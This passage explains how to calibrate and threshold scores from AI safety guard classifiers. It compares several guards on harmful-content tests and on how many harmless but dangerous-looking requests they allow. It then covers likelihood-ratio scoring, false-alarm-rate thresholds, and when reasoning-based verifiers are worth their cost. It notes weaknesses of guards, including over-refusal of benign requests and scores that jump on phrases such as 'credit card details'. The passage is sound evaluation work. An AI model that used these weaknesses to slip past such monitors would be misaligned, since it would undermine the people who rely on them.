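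The simplest threshold is 0.5. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) used it to compare 13 guards in *Safety Reconstructed*, arguing that users often don't know the share of harmful messages, which they would need to tune the threshold. The table shows average results on six test sets for some of the guards. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, reflects how well the scores rank harmful texts above harmless ones across all thresholds, while F1 is calculated at the 0.5 threshold. The last column comes from a seventh test, of harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito.

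| Guard | AUPRC | F1 at 0.5 | Harmless requests allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.773 | 0.353 | 97.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.877 | 0.746 | 89.8% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.718 | 0.357 | 98.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.781 | 94.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.841 | 0.758 | 93.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.828 | 80.2% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.849 | 87.9% |

A threshold of 0.5 can work badly. On one set of replies, the smallest ShieldGemma model had an AUPRC of 0.909 but an F1 of only 0.262 at that threshold. If nearly all of its flags were correct, that F1 means it caught only about 15% of the harmful replies. A lower threshold would have caught many more. Qwen3Guard, by contrast, blocked about a fifth of the harmless requests and might have done better with a higher threshold.

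LLaDA-Guard is the researchers' own model, so other teams need to repeat the comparison. Instead of reading the probability of a label given the text, it compares the probability of the text given each label:

score = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

If harmful and harmless texts are equally common, this difference is the log odds that the text is harmful. If only 1% of messages are harmful, a user can add ln(0.01 / 0.99) = −4.6 to the difference. In the researchers' tests, LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. They also found that the scores of guards that read a label token often jumped from low to near-certainty when a suspicious phrase such as "credit card details" appeared.

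A service can also choose a threshold based on the rate of false alarms it will accept. To keep that rate to about 1%, it can score 1,000 harmless messages and set the threshold so that only ten of them exceed it. This doesn't work if more than 1% of harmless messages score exactly 1.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports this problem in guards that check both images and text. A guard that only wrote a label had an ECE of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. A guard that reasoned first gave scores of almost exactly 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases. With false alarms limited to 1%, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

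### When to use a score and when to reason

A one-pass score is usually the better choice for ranking many items, especially when most of them would get the same written answer. It also takes much less computation, which matters for a search engine or filter that makes millions of judgments a day. If false alarms or misses become more or less acceptable, the user can move the threshold without running the model again.

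Reasoning is worth using when the judgment takes several steps, as in checking a proof or a long calculation. It is also worth trying when nearly all of a model's one-pass probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and the remaining differences don't separate right answers from wrong ones. The exact score may not matter for a single decision with a suitable threshold. If a user will act on any probability above 0.5, scores of 0.7 and 0.95 lead to the same action, so a more accurate answer helps the user more than a finer score.

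Some verifiers use both a direct token-level check and long reasoning. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes two, DyVe and FlexiVe, that switch between these methods depending on the difficulty of the case. For tasks that need both reasoning and a fine ranking, a user can average over a wide grading scale after the reasoning, as Kwok and colleagues did, or average the scores from several reasoning chains.
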